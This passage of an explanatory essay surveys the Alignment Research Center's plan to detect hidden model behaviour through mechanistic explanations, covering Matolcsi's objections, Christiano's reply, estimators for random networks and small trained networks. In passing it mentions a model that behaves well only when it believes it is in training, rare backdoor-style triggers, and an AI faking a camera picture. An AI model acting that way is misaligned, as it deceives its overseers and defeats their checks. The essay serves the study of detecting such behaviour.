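They argue that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models. The step from a false conjecture to real models seems too quick, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, and a few strange ones that nobody would train could refute it.

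A reader of ARC's post suggested a version about transformers, the networks behind language models. If a transformer predicts some source of text well, there should be short advice that shows why. But anyone can estimate how well it predicts by running it on sample texts, and ARC dropped its first version because of much the same weakness.

### What counts as a brute fact

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote several posts about why its plan might fail. ARC recommends them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He worried that a search for explanations would use up its compute rediscovering gravity, and he doubted the no-coincidence principle itself. ARC had usually found simple arguments behind famous mathematical statements, but it found none for the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square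 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, so ARC had to hold either that it was false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, which the network's weights can't explain. Anyone explaining GPT-2 therefore has to accept this as a brute fact about its training data. But if they can accept any regularity as a brute fact, they can also accept that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to. That would explain nothing about a model that behaves well only because it believes it is in training. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities could be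 accepted as brute facts.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a related difficulty. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to fill the shelves, and we can expect this without knowing where they bought it. Similarly, we could explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI system wants them to. That explanation fits a guarded diamond and a faked picture equally well, so a discriminator can't use it to tell them apart.

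Models also use tools. If a model writes code and runs it, its success depends partly on the program that runs the code, and an explanation drawn from the model's weights can't cover everything outside them. ARC's answer at the time was that the explanation should contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it predicts that it will succeed.

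The plan also has a practical problem, because ARC wants to build the explanation during training, but a company might only be adapting a model it trained years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about 0%, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20%.

### An explanation as large as the model

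Someone at ARC, almost certainly Christiano, answered these objections in 2026. The writer mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano is the centre's executive director, who announced a return that year in *Returning to ARC*.

In the reply, Christiano gives up the idea that some facts about a computation are brute. In 2025 ARC had considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as one. He now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess-playing network 96.2% less likely to win against a certain opponent, an estimator should be able to work that out from the network more accurately than it could by playing a number of games. Brute facts remain only where data come from the outside world.

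For such data, Christiano proposes preferring the simplest facts. A tiny part of the model's parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But as a fact about the data, "this particular model always behaves well" is roughly as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it. This is a sensible answer to Matolcsi's main objection, but ARC hasn't tested it, and Christiano says it has had less attention than the purely computational problem. Christiano largely agreed with Matolcsi about goals. If a model builds another AI system to do its work, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new system is trustworthy.

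Under the new plan, a network with a trillion parameters gets a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, which develops during training and helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The explanation omits small unstructured details. The estimator handles them by taking more time on each question, so nobody has to decide beforehand which facts to include.

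The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* had already set out the underlying hope in 2025, as the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where c is a context and x is random. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle promises an estimator for each type of network and, for every choice of θ, an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. For any ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

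- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what those random inputs would achieve.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a circuit reads 20 bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator without further advice would answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has accounted for only 100 of the roughly one million inputs. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC believes a short explanation exists, and the estimator needs that explanation as advice.

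The contexts prevent a trick. Without them, π could simply state the answer.

This principle again guarantees only that π exists, so ARC added a "train and explain" version. It requires that every training algorithm have a matching explaining algorithm that receives the same random seed and takes at most a constant factor longer. This is the requirement from Christiano's work on discriminators that advice be no harder to learn than the model, with a maximum length, a time limit and a numerical test added for the advice.

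As before, this would help someone who can watch the training, but not a buyer who receives only the finished weights. The principle also doesn't guarantee a discriminator for a rare trigger, because an average over contexts allows any error on one context in 2¹²⁸. A question about that context could need 128 bits of extra advice, and finding those bits by trial and error would be as hard as finding the trigger.

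Nobody knows what such an explanation would look like. One idea at ARC starts from AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any outside data. A short program and a random seed determine the network, but running that program means repeating the training. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

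### Random networks without samples

ARC has an estimator that beats sampling for networks with random weights, where no explanation is needed. To illustrate the idea, suppose a single neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The sum is normally distributed with standard deviation 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 random inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

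*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks of fully connected layers. The method describes the values in each layer by their averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate description of each layer from the one before. The last layer's description includes the average output, so the method doesn't need to run any inputs through the network.

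Sampling a network of width n takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed, ε is at most about 1/n and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. In theory, a wider network would restore the advantage.

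The method also estimates the probabilities of rare events, which matter most for hidden behaviour. The researchers replaced the last activation with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, then compared their estimate with one from 5,695 random samples, which took about as much computation. Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

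These networks were untrained, so they contained no structure to find. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. They expect that estimators for trained networks, or for networks chosen by an adversary, will need information about how the weights were produced.

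In 2026 ARC opened the problem to the public with a contest on random networks, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". One contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than random sampling on 50 networks in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The method improves on random sampling by using the same set of well-spaced inputs for every network, but it reveals nothing about how any of the networks works.

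### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain trained networks small enough to study by hand. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers, one at a time, and then output the position of the second-largest.

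| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully explained |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less explained |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not explained |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions. Within each region, the network computes a simple weighted difference. ARC used the weights to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of steps, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

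ARC also counts how much an explanation leaves to chance. In this case, ARC had to check 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, make four comparisons, and confirm two close matches that would each occur by luck about once in 2,000 cases. Together these come to about 40 bits of surprise. An explanation is complete if its surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC considers it plausible that this explanation meets that standard.

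Checking every region is impractical for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest number. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. Although ARC can't explain the trained network, it used what it had learned to design a better one by hand, which scores 99%. ARC says that estimating the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

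The 432-parameter network may still have an explanation despite this failure, because few people have looked for one, and they worked largely by hand. But language models can easily do the same task, and ARC regards fully understanding networks like this one as practically a prerequisite for understanding language models.

Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.
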